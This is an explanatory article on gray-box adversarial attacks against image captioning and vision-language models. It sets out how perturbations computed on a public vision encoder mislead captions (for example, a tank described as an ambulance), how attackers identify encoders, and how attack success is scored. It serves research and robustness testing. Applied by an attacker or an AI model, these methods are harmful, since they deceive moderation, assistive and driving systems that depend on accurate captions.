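# Gray-box adversarial attacks on image captioning models

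## How captioning models work and why small image changes can mislead them

An image captioning model takes an image and produces text that describes it. Some models only write captions, while vision-language models also answer questions about images and act as captioning models when a user asks for a description. Uses of captioning models include content moderation, driving systems and assistive tools for people with impaired sight.

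An adversarial attack on a captioning model alters an image, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model describe it incorrectly. The attack is gray-box if the attacker knows only part of the model. The known part is usually the one that processes the image, because developers often take that part ready-made from a public release.

*I See Dead People* (Lapid and Sipper, 2023) gives an example using Grant Wood's painting *American Gothic*. The attacked model correctly captioned the original image as a man and a woman posing for a picture, but after a small change to the image, it described a table with a bunch of stuffed animals on top. Lapid and Sipper computed the change without using the part of the model that writes captions.

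### One image through the model

The common design has three parts, which *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists as a visual backbone, a connector and a language model. The visual backbone, or vision encoder, turns the image into vectors of numbers called features. The connector converts the features into inputs that the language model can process. The language model, or language decoder, then writes the description.

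ViT-GPT2 is a simple example, with a Vision Transformer (ViT) as its encoder and GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, as its decoder. Lapid and Sipper chose it because it was the most used image-to-text model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers learned in training), configuration and preprocessing settings from NLP Connect's *vit-gpt2-image-captioning* page.

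*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT, which cuts an image into square patches. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches of side P. ViT-GPT2 uses 224 × 224 pixel images and 16 × 16 pixel patches, so N is 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The encoder multiplies these by a learned matrix to get one vector per patch, then adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts an extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

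The 197 vectors then pass through 12 layers. Each layer mixes information from all the vectors into every one of them, so changing a pixel in one corner can affect the features of the opposite corner. The output is 196 patch tokens, one for each region of the image, and the class token, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues use to summarize the whole image.

Lapid and Sipper describe these features as going straight into GPT-2, so the connector has almost no role in this model. GPT-2 generates the caption piece by piece, and each piece depends on the features and the words so far.

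According to *DistilVit ~ Image Captioning Model*, the developer of ViT-GPT2 started with a public Google encoder and then fine-tuned the model, training it further on captions. The encoder inside ViT-GPT2 may therefore differ from Google's original, so anyone repeating the attack would be safer using the copy in the ViT-GPT2 release.

LLaVA, short for Large Language and Vision Assistant, shows the current pattern. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, treats it as a minimal template for models built around a language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, describe the original version. Its encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. If X is the image and g the encoder, the features are Z = g(X), and the connector is a single learned matrix W:

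H = W · Z

The vectors in H have the same length as the language model's word vectors. LLaVA joins H to the word vectors of the user's prompt, and Vicuna, an open chat model, writes the answer from the combined sequence.

The next version, LLaVA-1.5, replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the input size to 336 × 336 pixels. *Imp* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 24 × 24 = 576 patch tokens. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a configuration in which each token has 1,024 numbers before the connector and 5,120 after it. The encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the decoder's 7 or 13 billion. The model is still used as a test bed, for instance in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), which pairs its 24-layer encoder with the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Vicuna.

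Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, write the last step of such a model as a product of probabilities:

p(y | image, prompt) = ∏ p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, z_m, z_t)

Here yᵢ is the i-th piece of the description, z_m is the converted image features, and z_t is the prompt. The decoder receives information about the image only through z_m, which depends on the image only through the encoder. An attacker who can shift the encoder's features far enough in the right direction can therefore change the description, even without knowing what the decoder is.

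LLaVA's training makes that route easier to find. Its developers first trained only the connector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the connector and the language model together. They never changed the encoder's weights, so LLaVA contains the same CLIP encoder that anyone can download. A company that used the same method with a secret language model would still be using a public encoder.

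The effect of an image change also depends on which of the encoder's outputs go to the language model. Mei and colleagues point out that large vision-language models typically use the patch tokens, not the class token. A change that moves the class token a long way may move the patch tokens much less.

### Measuring how far the features have moved

Attackers need a number for how alike two sets of features are, and many use cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

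cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction). For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, although the second is twice as long. Squared distance ranks the two pairs in the opposite order, giving 2 for the first pair and 25 for the second. Two attacks on the same encoder can therefore have different objectives if they use different measures. Lapid and Sipper use cosine similarity, whereas Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, use the mean squared difference.

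### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) define an adversarial example as an input with a small but intentionally worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer. They had classifiers in mind, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A captioning model gives a wrong answer when its description does not fit the image, and detecting this requires a caption score or a judge.

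"Small" needs a definition too. The usual one is a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the change to every single pixel value:

|x_adv − x| ≤ ε for every pixel value

The cap does not limit how many values may change, so the attacker may alter all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224-pixel colour image at once.

Papers state ε in two ways. Some scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and write, for example, ε = 0.05. Others write ε as a fraction such as 8/255, because the ordinary 8-bit image format stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Multiplying the decimal by 255 gives the numerator, so 0.05 is 12.75/255, which is about 60 percent larger than the common 8/255 and more than three times 4/255. Because an 8-bit file stores only whole numbers, an ε of 0.05 allows each value in a saved image to change by at most 12.

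| Budget, 0 to 1 scale | In 255ths | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0078 | 2/255 | Mei and colleagues |
| 0.0157 | 4/255 | Mei and colleagues |
| 0.0314 | 8/255 | common elsewhere |
| 0.05 | 12.75/255 | Lapid and Sipper; Zini and colleagues |
| 0.1 | 25.5/255 | Lapid and Sipper; Zini and colleagues |
| 0.2 | 51/255 | Lapid and Sipper; Zini and colleagues |
| 0.3 | 76.5/255 | Lapid and Sipper |

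The smallest budget in two of these papers is well above the largest in the third, so a fair comparison of their success rates has to allow for that difference. The top of the range, 0.3, is also hard to call small, since it lets every value move by almost a third of the full scale. Lapid and Sipper themselves suggest that very large perturbations may leave noticeable artifacts.

Many encoders rescale pixel values before using them, so the same numerical limit on pixel changes allows a different amount of change if it is applied after rescaling. For instance, Goodfellow and colleagues use ε = 0.007 on an image classifier called GoogLeNet and explain that this equals one 8-bit step after the model's conversion. On a 0 to 1 scale, one step is 0.0039. Comparing two tests therefore requires checking where in the code the limit applies.

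### Why small changes add up

Suppose one encoder feature were a plain weighted sum of pixel values, and the description would change if this feature rose by 1.8. Suppose also that each pixel has one value, with a weight of 3 or −3. The budget is 0.05.

The attacker brightens each pixel of weight 3 by 0.05 and darkens each pixel of weight −3 by 0.05. Each change raises the feature by 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, so changing twelve pixels raises it by 12 × 0.15 = 1.8, which is enough. If each pixel could change by only 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, the attacker would need to change 153 such pixels, out of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

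Goodfellow and colleagues generalize this. If a sum has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m, a perturbation within the budget ε can change the sum by as much as ε · m · n. Because ε does not grow with n, very small changes to individual pixels can add up to a large change in the sum when an image has enough pixels.

Random noise of the same size does not have this effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. If the attacker in the example picked the direction of each of the twelve changes by coin toss, the feature would reach 1.8 only if all twelve were right, which would happen on average once in 4,096 tries.

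The effect is easy to reproduce on a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6 percent of the images. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99 percent. That shift is large, but the digits stay readable because the images are almost pure black and white. The same one-step method, with a shift of 0.1, gave an error rate of about 87 percent on a deeper network for small colour photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as evidence that deep networks also behave linearly enough for small changes to accumulate.

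Real encoders are not linear, however, and the twelve-pixel example leaves a good deal out:

- The weights do not stay put. In a real encoder the effect of a pixel depends on the rest of the image, including the changes already made to it, so the best direction shifts as the attack proceeds.
- Features share pixels. LLaVA-1.5 computes 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 feature numbers from 338,688 pixel values, and a change that helps with one feature may hurt another.
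- Some pixels have no room to move. A fully white pixel cannot get brighter.
- Nobody knows a threshold like 1.8 for a real captioning model. Features can shift a long way while the decoder still produces an acceptable description.

The example shows why a small budget can be enough, but not how many pixels or how large a budget an attack on a given encoder will need.

### Projected gradient descent

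Since the best direction keeps changing, attackers usually take many small steps and recompute the direction at each step. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) made the usual benchmark for testing robustness to adversarial attacks.

The attacker first chooses a loss, a single number that measures progress. In a gray-box attack it can be the cosine similarity between the features of the altered image and those of the original. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. One PGD update is

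xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

where xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇L is the gradient, α is the step size and Π stands for the return to the budget: any value more than ε from the original goes back to the nearest allowed value. Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 1. The plus sign raises the loss. An attacker who wants to lower it, as with the cosine similarity just mentioned, uses a minus.

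For example, suppose a pixel value starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02. If the gradient there is positive for three steps, the first two raise the value to 0.52 and 0.54. The third would raise it to 0.56, which is outside the budget, so Π sets it to 0.55. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step lowers the value to 0.53. All the other values are updated in the same way at the same time. A single step with α = ε is the older fast gradient sign method, the linear recipe from the digit experiment.

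A loss defined on the encoder's features requires gradients only through the encoder, so the attacker does not need the connector or the decoder.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjecture that other gradient-based methods will not find much better adversarial images. Their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, so applying it to large vision encoders is an assumption. A harmful perturbation may also exist even when a PGD run fails to find one.

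The number and type of steps also vary between papers. Mei and colleagues take 100 steps of 1/255. Lapid and Sipper replace the sign step with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each value based on past gradients. Zini and colleagues name an iterative sign method with 50 steps, but their printed algorithm uses the raw gradient rather than its sign. Anyone repeating their test would need to find out which version was run, because the same α can change the image by very different amounts in the two.

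### Access and goals

Researchers classify attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through all of it. With gray-box access, the attacker knows only part of the model, here usually the vision encoder's weights. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs. Usage varies; for example, Zini and colleagues call their encoder-only attack white-box.

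*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal independently of the attacker's access. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong description, such as one that mentions stuffed animals in *American Gothic*. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the description in advance, as when Zini and colleagues altered a picture of a military tank so that a model described an ambulance.

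## Setting out what the attacker knows

The label gray-box covers very different attackers. One may hold an exact copy of the encoder in a captioning service, while another knows only that the encoder is some version of CLIP. The first can compute exact gradients for the encoder and the second cannot, so a success rate for one says little about the other. A tester therefore needs to write down the attacker's access before running any attack. Seven facts matter most:

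1. The encoder's weights. PGD needs the actual numbers, so an attacker who knows only the encoder's name must be able to download it, and one who knows only its architecture is stuck.
2. Whether the developer fine-tuned the encoder. If so, the public original and the copy in service differ, and the tester should record which one the attacker holds.
3. The connector's design and, separately, its weights. An attacker who knows only the design can train a substitute.
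4. The language decoder, including any private fine-tuning.
5. The prompt. Some connectors take the prompt as an input, so it can change the image information that reaches the decoder as well as the wording of the answer.
6. Image preprocessing. A service may resize, crop or compress an upload before the encoder processes it, and each of these steps alters the perturbation.
7. The right to submit queries: how many, and whether the service returns only text or also probabilities.

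Suppose a company followed the LLaVA-1.5 method but used a secret language model. An outside attacker could reasonably be assumed to have the public CLIP weights, which the company did not fine-tune, and the public preprocessing settings. The attacker would know that the connector is a two-layer network but not have its weights, and would know nothing about the decoder or the prompt. They could submit one image and make no trial queries. Changing any one of these assumptions, such as allowing a thousand trial queries, defines a different attacker and calls for a different test.

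### From public teachers to public encoders

The idea of attacking a system through its public part comes from research on transfer learning. In transfer learning, a developer copies most layers of a large public model (the teacher), adds a new final layer and trains the result (the student) on a smaller dataset. The developer often freezes the copied layers, leaving their weights unchanged.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, assumed an attacker with white-box access to the teacher and black-box access to the student. The attacker picks a source image xₛ and a target image xₜ, and looks for an altered image x′ that solves

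minimise D( T_K(x′), T_K(xₜ) ) subject to d(x′, xₛ) < P

where T_K is the output of the teacher's K-th layer, D is the distance between two such outputs, d measures visible distortion and P is the distortion budget. Each layer receives only what the previous one passes on. If the student kept the first K layers and the two outputs match exactly, the student must give both images the same label, whatever its later layers do. The same reasoning applies to a captioning model, with the encoder in place of the first K layers.

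Targeted attacks usually succeeded when the student had kept nearly all of the teacher and almost never when the developer had retrained everything, though untargeted ones still fooled the retrained student in more than a third of cases:

| Student's task | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
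| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | none of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

This is the best early evidence for putting fine-tuning on the list, but some of the drop may come from other differences among the four students. Their tasks and distortion budgets vary, and the flower model has a different kind of teacher from the others.

Wang, Yao and colleagues also tried a standard white-box attack that made the teacher mislabel an image, and then gave the image to the student. Fewer than 0.3 percent of these images fooled the student, because the student had a different final layer and different labels. The attacker can exploit a shared component's features, but an attack on the teacher's outputs makes poor use of them. *Headless Horseman* (2020) developed the approach of attacking features further, and reports attacks that need no access to the victim's classification layer and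 no knowledge of its labels. One of these attacks lowered an image classifier's accuracy by over 40 percent.

Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, brought the approach to captioning. They started from a blank image and changed it until the encoder's features resembled those of a real photograph. The result looked like noise to a person, but the model often gave it the photograph's caption. Across 1,000 photographs, the two captions matched word for word for 74 percent with one captioning model and 81 percent with another. The attacker had the weights of both models' fine-tuned encoders, so these figures do not show how well the attack would have worked with the original public weights.

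Other attacks on captioning models at the time needed more access. Lapid and Sipper describe the best known of them, *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), as white-box. *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (Aafaq and Akhtar, 2021) also attacks the encoder layer that feeds the language model instead of sending gradients back through the language model itself.

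The phrase "realistic gray box assumptions" comes from a study of classifiers that label memes as hateful or not, using both the picture and its text. Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, argued that real attackers usually sit between full access and none, because developers build on public parts. They compared five attackers by the share of correctly classified memes that each could flip by changing the image:

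| What the attacker has | Memes flipped |
|---|---|
| No expertise, adds random noise | 5–8% |
| Expertise and unrelated public vision models | 12–17% |
| The training dataset | 44% |
| The image feature extractor | 45% |
| The whole model | 98% |

The last two rows come from different models, so the difference between them does not show how much an attacker loses by not knowing the rest of the model. The 45 percent is for classifiers that use a public object detector without fine-tuning it, and the 98 percent is for classifiers whose developers trained the image part themselves. On the detector-based classifiers, the full-access attack reached only 24 percent. Evtimov and colleagues call that a lower bound because they had to work around a step in the detector that gradients cannot pass through.

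The more reliable finding is that an attacker needed the private system's training data to flip a little under half of the memes against one kind of model, but only a free download to do the same against the other.

### One attacker, several labels

By 2023 researchers were applying the same assumption to vision-language models. *INSTRUCTTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who knows the encoder but not the language model or the prompt. The attacker also knows what the service is for, such as describing medical scans, and can use this to guess likely prompts. In *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the gray-box attacker has the encoder's weights and the connector's design, but not the connector's weights or anything about the language model.

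The table compares these studies against the list of facts. The queries column counts only queries used to make the image, not the final submission.

| Study | Encoder weights | Connector | Decoder | Prompt | Queries | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yao and colleagues | teacher's | none | final layers unknown | none | none, or a few to identify the teacher | white-box teacher, black-box student |
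| Chaturvedi and Garain | yes, as fine-tuned | not needed | not needed | none | none | gray-box |
| Evtimov and colleagues, extractor attacker | yes, never fine-tuned | not needed | rest of classifier unknown | meme text known | none | gray-box |
| Lapid and Sipper | yes | almost none in this model | not needed | none | none | gray-box |
| Wang, Ma and colleagues | yes | substitute | unknown | unknown, but purpose known | none | gray-box |
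| Zhang and colleagues | yes, never fine-tuned | design only | unknown | not specified | none | gray-box |
| Zini and colleagues | yes | not needed | not needed | not needed | none | white-box |

Lapid and Sipper's attack and Zini and colleagues' attack both use the weights of the target model's encoder. Lapid and Sipper call theirs "gray-box" because the attacker has access to only part of the model, while Zini and colleagues call theirs "white-box" because the attacker has full access to the part the attack uses. Comparing Zini and colleagues' success rates with those of other "white-box" attacks would therefore mean comparing an attack that ignores the decoder with attacks that compute gradients through it.

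Zhang and colleagues do not list the prompt as either known or unknown to their attacker, although the Q-Former, one type of connector they attack, takes it as an input. None of the seven threat models in the table lists preprocessing as a separate item. A component that is "not needed" may still be known to the attacker. ViT-GPT2 is entirely public, for example, so anyone attacking it could also have the decoder. Lapid and Sipper show that an attack can work without the decoder, but they do not show that real attackers lack it.

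Attacks that use a surrogate model are labeled less consistently. AttackVLM, by Zhao and colleagues (2023), uses public models such as CLIP to compute altered images, then submits them to other vision-language models. Zini and colleagues call it black-box, as do Wang, Ma and colleagues. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, by Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), lists it under gray-box attacks but describes its adversary as having only black-box access to the system. Another survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), also cites it as gray-box.

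An attack that uses a surrogate with a CLIP encoder can reasonably be called gray-box or black-box, depending on the victim. If the victim contains the same encoder, the attack is gray-box, because the attacker has part of the victim, perhaps without knowing it. The attack is black-box if the victim has a different encoder, and the attacker must then rely on transfer. Averaging results over both kinds of victim hides this difference, even when the altered images are the same.

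Formal definitions do not settle what counts as gray-box knowledge. Ye and colleagues define it as the set {x, y, A}, which contains the inputs, the model's outputs and its architecture. White-box knowledge adds the weights and gradients. Read literally, the gray-box set excludes weights, so an attacker with the encoder's weights falls between the two definitions. The set also includes the model's outputs, which Lapid and Sipper's attacker never uses. The accompanying text is looser and allows partial knowledge such as intermediate features.

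In the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025), gray-box attacks cover a range of attacker knowledge. An attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data. Another common assumption is that the attacker knows the feature representation and has data similar to the training data. This last description is the closest match for an attacker who knows the encoder, although an encoder-only attack does not need the data.

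NIST defines "white-box" much more strictly than most researchers do, requiring the attacker to have full knowledge of the system, including its training data. By that definition, Zini and colleagues' attack is gray-box. So is an attack by someone who has all of a captioning model's weights but not its training data, though most papers would call that white-box. NIST wrote these definitions for predictive systems such as classifiers, so applying them to models that write text takes some interpretation.

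NIST's most useful distinction for a tester is between an attacker's knowledge and capabilities. Query access and control over the images that the model processes are both capabilities. An attacker may know the encoder but be unable to query the model, or have unlimited queries without knowing anything about the model. The first six items on the list are knowledge, and the seventh is a capability. A test report that only labels an attack white-box, gray-box or black-box leaves out at least one of the two.

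### Would a real attacker have the encoder?

The assumption holds only if the attacker can identify the deployed encoder and obtain a copy of it.

There is good evidence of encoder reuse in the vision-language models of 2023 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues report that BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, like LLaVA, use a public encoder unchanged, either CLIP's or that of a related project, EVA-CLIP. *PA-Attack* (2026) points to the same kind of encoder in models built on three language models, Vicuna, Yi and DeepSeek. Ye and colleagues say that current practice is to freeze the encoder while training the connector and the language model. They consider this a weakness because the encoder gets no safety training.

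Limited data helps to explain why developers freeze layers. When Wang, Yao and colleagues cut the training set for their face model from 90 images per person to 50, the version with only its last layer retrained still reached 97.69 percent accuracy. Retraining two more layers reduced accuracy to 19.1 percent. A large company with plenty of data has less reason to freeze layers, so the assumption probably fits small developers better.

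Even a claim that an encoder was not fine-tuned needs checking. The four InstructBLIP versions that Zhang and colleagues tested have the same encoder except for the weights of a normalisation layer at its output, so an attack that matches features after this layer would use slightly wrong values. The encoder in ViT-GPT2 may differ more from its public original, since the developer fine-tuned that model. A tester with access to the deployed model should compare its encoder with the public file, layer by layer, before assuming they are the same.

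Developers also often name their encoder in technical reports while keeping their prompts and language models private, as Wang, Ma and colleagues note. Their example is FireLLaVA, a commercial model with a customised language model and a standard CLIP encoder. A gray-box test is meant to represent this situation.

Zini and colleagues give a different reason: many competitive vision-language models are open, so an attacker can prepare an image on an open model and use it against any system with the same architecture or encoder. But if the target is an unmodified open model, the attacker also has the decoder and could run a full white-box attack. Encoder-only access is a realistic limit when the target combines an open encoder with private components. A shared architecture is also not enough for the attacker to compute the target's gradients, because encoders with the same design but different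 weights have different gradients. Zini and colleagues mention that the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models share an encoder, but this remark is part of a comparison of sizes and does not establish that the weights are identical.

Keeping the encoder's name secret offers limited protection when there are few candidate encoders. Chaturvedi and Garain argue that their attack becomes black-box if the victim uses a public encoder without fine-tuning, because the attacker can make one adversarial image for each candidate and submit them all. This works only if the right encoder is on the attacker's list and the service accepts several attempts.

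An attacker with a few queries may be able to identify the encoder first. Wang, Yao and colleagues did this for students that had retrained only their last layer, whose scores for an image x are

S(x) = W · T(x) + B

where T(x) is the teacher's features, W is the last layer's weights and B is a fixed set of offsets. For each candidate teacher they made images whose features were close to zero. If the guess is right, W · T(x) nearly vanishes and the scores come out almost equal, because the offsets are. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the values are equal and close to 1 when a few dominate. Across seven students and seven candidate teachers, every correct match scored below 0.058 and every wrong one above 0.443. The method could even distinguish two releases of the same Google model.

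The method failed on the traffic sign and flower models, which had more retrained layers. It also needs the scores for every class, and a captioning service usually returns only text, so it may not work there. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) continued this line of work and showed that identifying the teacher can help with other attacks, such as stealing the model.

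Preprocessing has been tested the least. Lapid and Sipper sent their altered images to the copy of ViT-GPT2 hosted by Hugging Face, without knowing how the site had deployed it, and report getting the same captions as on their own machine. This result favors the attacker, but the preprocessing settings were public and the host had little reason to change them. A service that compresses uploads or cuts large images into tiles would be a harder test.

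The assumption that the attacker knows the encoder is hardest to justify for recent models. Every model named above as keeping a public encoder unchanged dates from 2024 or earlier, so these examples are not evidence of what the developers of 2025 and 2026 models do. Zini and colleagues attacked four open models in 2026, using each model's own encoder. Those encoders have 125, 424, 442 and 670 million parameters, so the models do not all share one encoder. For a recent model, the tester has to check the developer's report or the released weights to see whether the encoder is public and unchanged. If the developer trained it privately or fine-tuned it without releasing the result, an outside attacker does not have it and must work from a surrogate. An insider or someone who has stolen the weights might still have it, and a test that assumes a known encoder should then name that person as the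 attacker.

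## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

An attacker who wants a content filter to miss a picture may need only a wrong caption. One who wants a military tank to pass as an ambulance needs the caption to mention an ambulance, and one who wants the caption to include a web address needs every character of the address to be correct. The same captions can give a high success rate for the first goal and a rate near zero for the last, so a tester should choose the goal before reading any captions.

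Suppose the original photograph shows a tank in a field, and the attacker's target text is "a white ambulance parked on a city street". The possible goals, from easiest to hardest, are:

| Goal | An output that meets it | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong description | a pile of rocks on a beach | A human or model judge who checks the output against the original image |
| A chosen object or keyword | an ambulance beside a tent | A keyword search that accepts synonyms |
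| A chosen meaning | a white emergency medical vehicle waits by the road in a town | A human or model judge who compares the output with the target |
| Exact wording | a white ambulance parked on a city street | A character-by-character comparison |

An attack can change a model's response far more often than it produces the attacker's target. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) added perturbations to photographs and compared 6,615 responses from open vision-language models with the responses to the clean photographs. A plain text comparison showed a change in 66.4 percent of them. A language-model judge found some trace of the attacker's target in 0.756 percent, and the target's actual wording in two responses. The attacker used complete surrogate models to make the images, so these rates do not carry over to encoder-only attacks.

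The 66.4 percent also includes harmless rewording, and the judge found a substantial or complete change in only 46.6 percent. Even a change in meaning is not always an error. Zini and colleagues score untargeted attacks by asking a judge whether the descriptions of the original and altered images differ in meaning. "A dog in a meadow" and "a green hillside in summer" differ in meaning, but both could fit the same photograph. A safer test is whether the description of the altered image is false of the original, leaving out images that the model described wrongly before the attack.

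Keyword rules vary from paper to paper. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) assigns three keywords to each target and asks GPT-4o whether the description mentions or implies them. It reports how often at least one, at least two and all three are matched. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) has GPT-4o extract nouns from the target's caption, accepts synonyms, and reports matches for any, most or all of them. If the keywords are "ambulance", "city" and "street", an output about an empty street passes the loosest version of either rule. A simple keyword search would also accept "there is no ambulance here" because it ignores negation.

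Matching the target caption word for word is the easiest goal to check, once the tester has decided how to treat capitals and punctuation. But correct paraphrases count as failures under this test, so a low exact-match rate is weak evidence that an attack failed to convey the chosen meaning.

### Scores based on shared words

METEOR, a score from machine translation research, pairs up the words of two texts and accepts shared stems and synonyms as well as identical words. P is the share of the output's words that have a match, and R is the share of the target's words that do. In the original version,

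F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

METEOR = F × (1 − 0.5 × (c/m)³)

where m is the number of matched words and c is the number of unbroken runs they form. Later versions use different weights, so a test report should name the version.

If the attacked model writes "a white truck parked on a city street", seven of the eight words match the target, so P, R and F are all 0.875. The matches form two runs, "a white" and "parked on a city street", so the score is 0.875 × (1 − 0.5 × (2/7)³) = 0.86. The output scores very high even though it lacks the one word the attacker needed.

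CIDEr gives more weight to rare words. It turns each caption into a list of word weights, with larger weights for words that appear in few captions of a reference collection, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. It does the same for sequences of two, three and four words and averages the results. Suppose the weights are 7 for "ambulance", 4 for "truck", 3 for "parked" and "city", 2 for "white" and "street", and 0 for "a" and "on". The single-word part is then

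(2² + 3² + 3² + 2²) / (√75 × √42) = 26 / 56.1 = 0.46

CIDEr therefore penalises the missing ambulance more than METEOR does. But both scores fail on a good paraphrase that shares no words with the target:

| Measure | "a white truck parked on a city street" | "emergency medical vehicle near some buildings" |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR, original version | 0.86 | 0 |
| CIDEr, single-word part | 0.46 | 0 |
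| Contains "ambulance" | no | no |
| Exact wording | no | no |
| Describes an ambulance | no | yes |

CIDEr also suits targeted attacks poorly for a more basic reason. As *CapArena* (2025) explains, it measures consensus across several reference captions, and a targeted attack usually has only one target text. It works better for untargeted tests, where the tester can compare outputs with several human captions of the original image. For one simple captioning model, Aafaq and Akhtar report that CIDEr fell from 77.0 on clean images to 23.6 at ε = 0.05. This average shows that the captions got worse, but not how many became wrong.

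Aafaq and Akhtar also use METEOR as a threshold, counting a targeted attack as successful if the score exceeds 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25. The choice of criterion greatly affects the success rate, which at ε = 0.05 was 71.3 percent on one model with the lowest threshold and 31.9 percent with exact matching. The lowest threshold is also lenient. On two basic models, captions of clean images averaged only 0.21 to 0.22 against the human captions, and captions of attacked images still averaged 0.10 to 0.14. A caption can therefore score close to 0.15 even after an attack has made it a much worse description of the image.

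An output that is partly right can also fall below the pass mark. One of their targets was a black and white dog sitting next to a bottle, and "a dog looking around with open mouth" scored below 0.15. That caption would be a success for an attacker who wanted a dog, but not for one who wanted the whole scene.

Neither METEOR nor CIDEr follows human ratings closely. On 17,794 image-caption pairs, *VCRScore* (2025) found a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.468 for METEOR and 0.522 for CIDEr, where 1 means identical rankings. CLIPScore, which compares a caption with the image itself, reached 0.652. These correlations do not guarantee that a score can distinguish "a man riding a horse" from "a horse riding a man". *BEiTScore* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this kind largely leave out complex relationships between image and text.

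### Why a higher CLIP score may not mean success

"CLIP score" can mean CLIPScore, which compares a caption with an image using CLIP's text and image encoders. In many attack papers, it instead means a comparison of the output with the target text, using only the text encoder. Computing CLIPScore on the altered image is risky because an image that misleads CLIP's image encoder can also distort the score. Testers who use CLIPScore should compute it on the original or target image instead.

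Wang, Ma and colleagues use the text version. In their attack on LLaVA-1.5, the mean score against the target text rose from 0.372 for clean images to 0.459 for attacked ones. Yet GPT-4, as the judge, accepted only 41 of the 1,000 outputs.

These results are consistent. The baseline for this test is 0.372, which comes from descriptions of clean images unrelated to the targets, and 0.459 is modestly higher. A mean can also rise because many outputs move slightly towards their targets without reaching them. In one failed attack, the target described two giraffes with a man and a woman, but the output mentioned only the giraffes and not the people.

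The choice of text encoder affects the score more than the attack does. Wang, Ma and colleagues averaged the scores from five versions of CLIP, which ranged from 0.244 to 0.478 for the clean LLaVA-1.5 outputs and from 0.351 to 0.549 for the attacked outputs.

CLIP score also does not rank models by their vulnerability. Under the same attack, the mean score was 0.697 for InstructBLIP and 0.588 for BLIP-2, but the judge accepted 300 outputs from InstructBLIP and 519 from BLIP-2. Differences in the length and style of the two models' answers may explain part of this mismatch. CLIP score is most useful for comparing one model's clean and attacked outputs with the same text encoder, as a sign that the attack is moving the description in the intended direction.

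### Language models as judges

A language-model judge reads the output and the target and answers a question about them. It can recognise that "emergency medical vehicle" and "ambulance" mean the same thing, which word-matching scores cannot. But its verdict depends on the question, and tests that seem similar use different questions.

Wang, Ma and colleagues say their judge decides whether two texts have the same meaning, but they prompt it to check whether the texts describe "the same objects or things". An output with the right objects in the wrong arrangement could therefore pass. Zini and colleagues ask whether the texts share a main idea, object or action, so a lenient judge might accept the truck in place of the ambulance because both are parked on a street.

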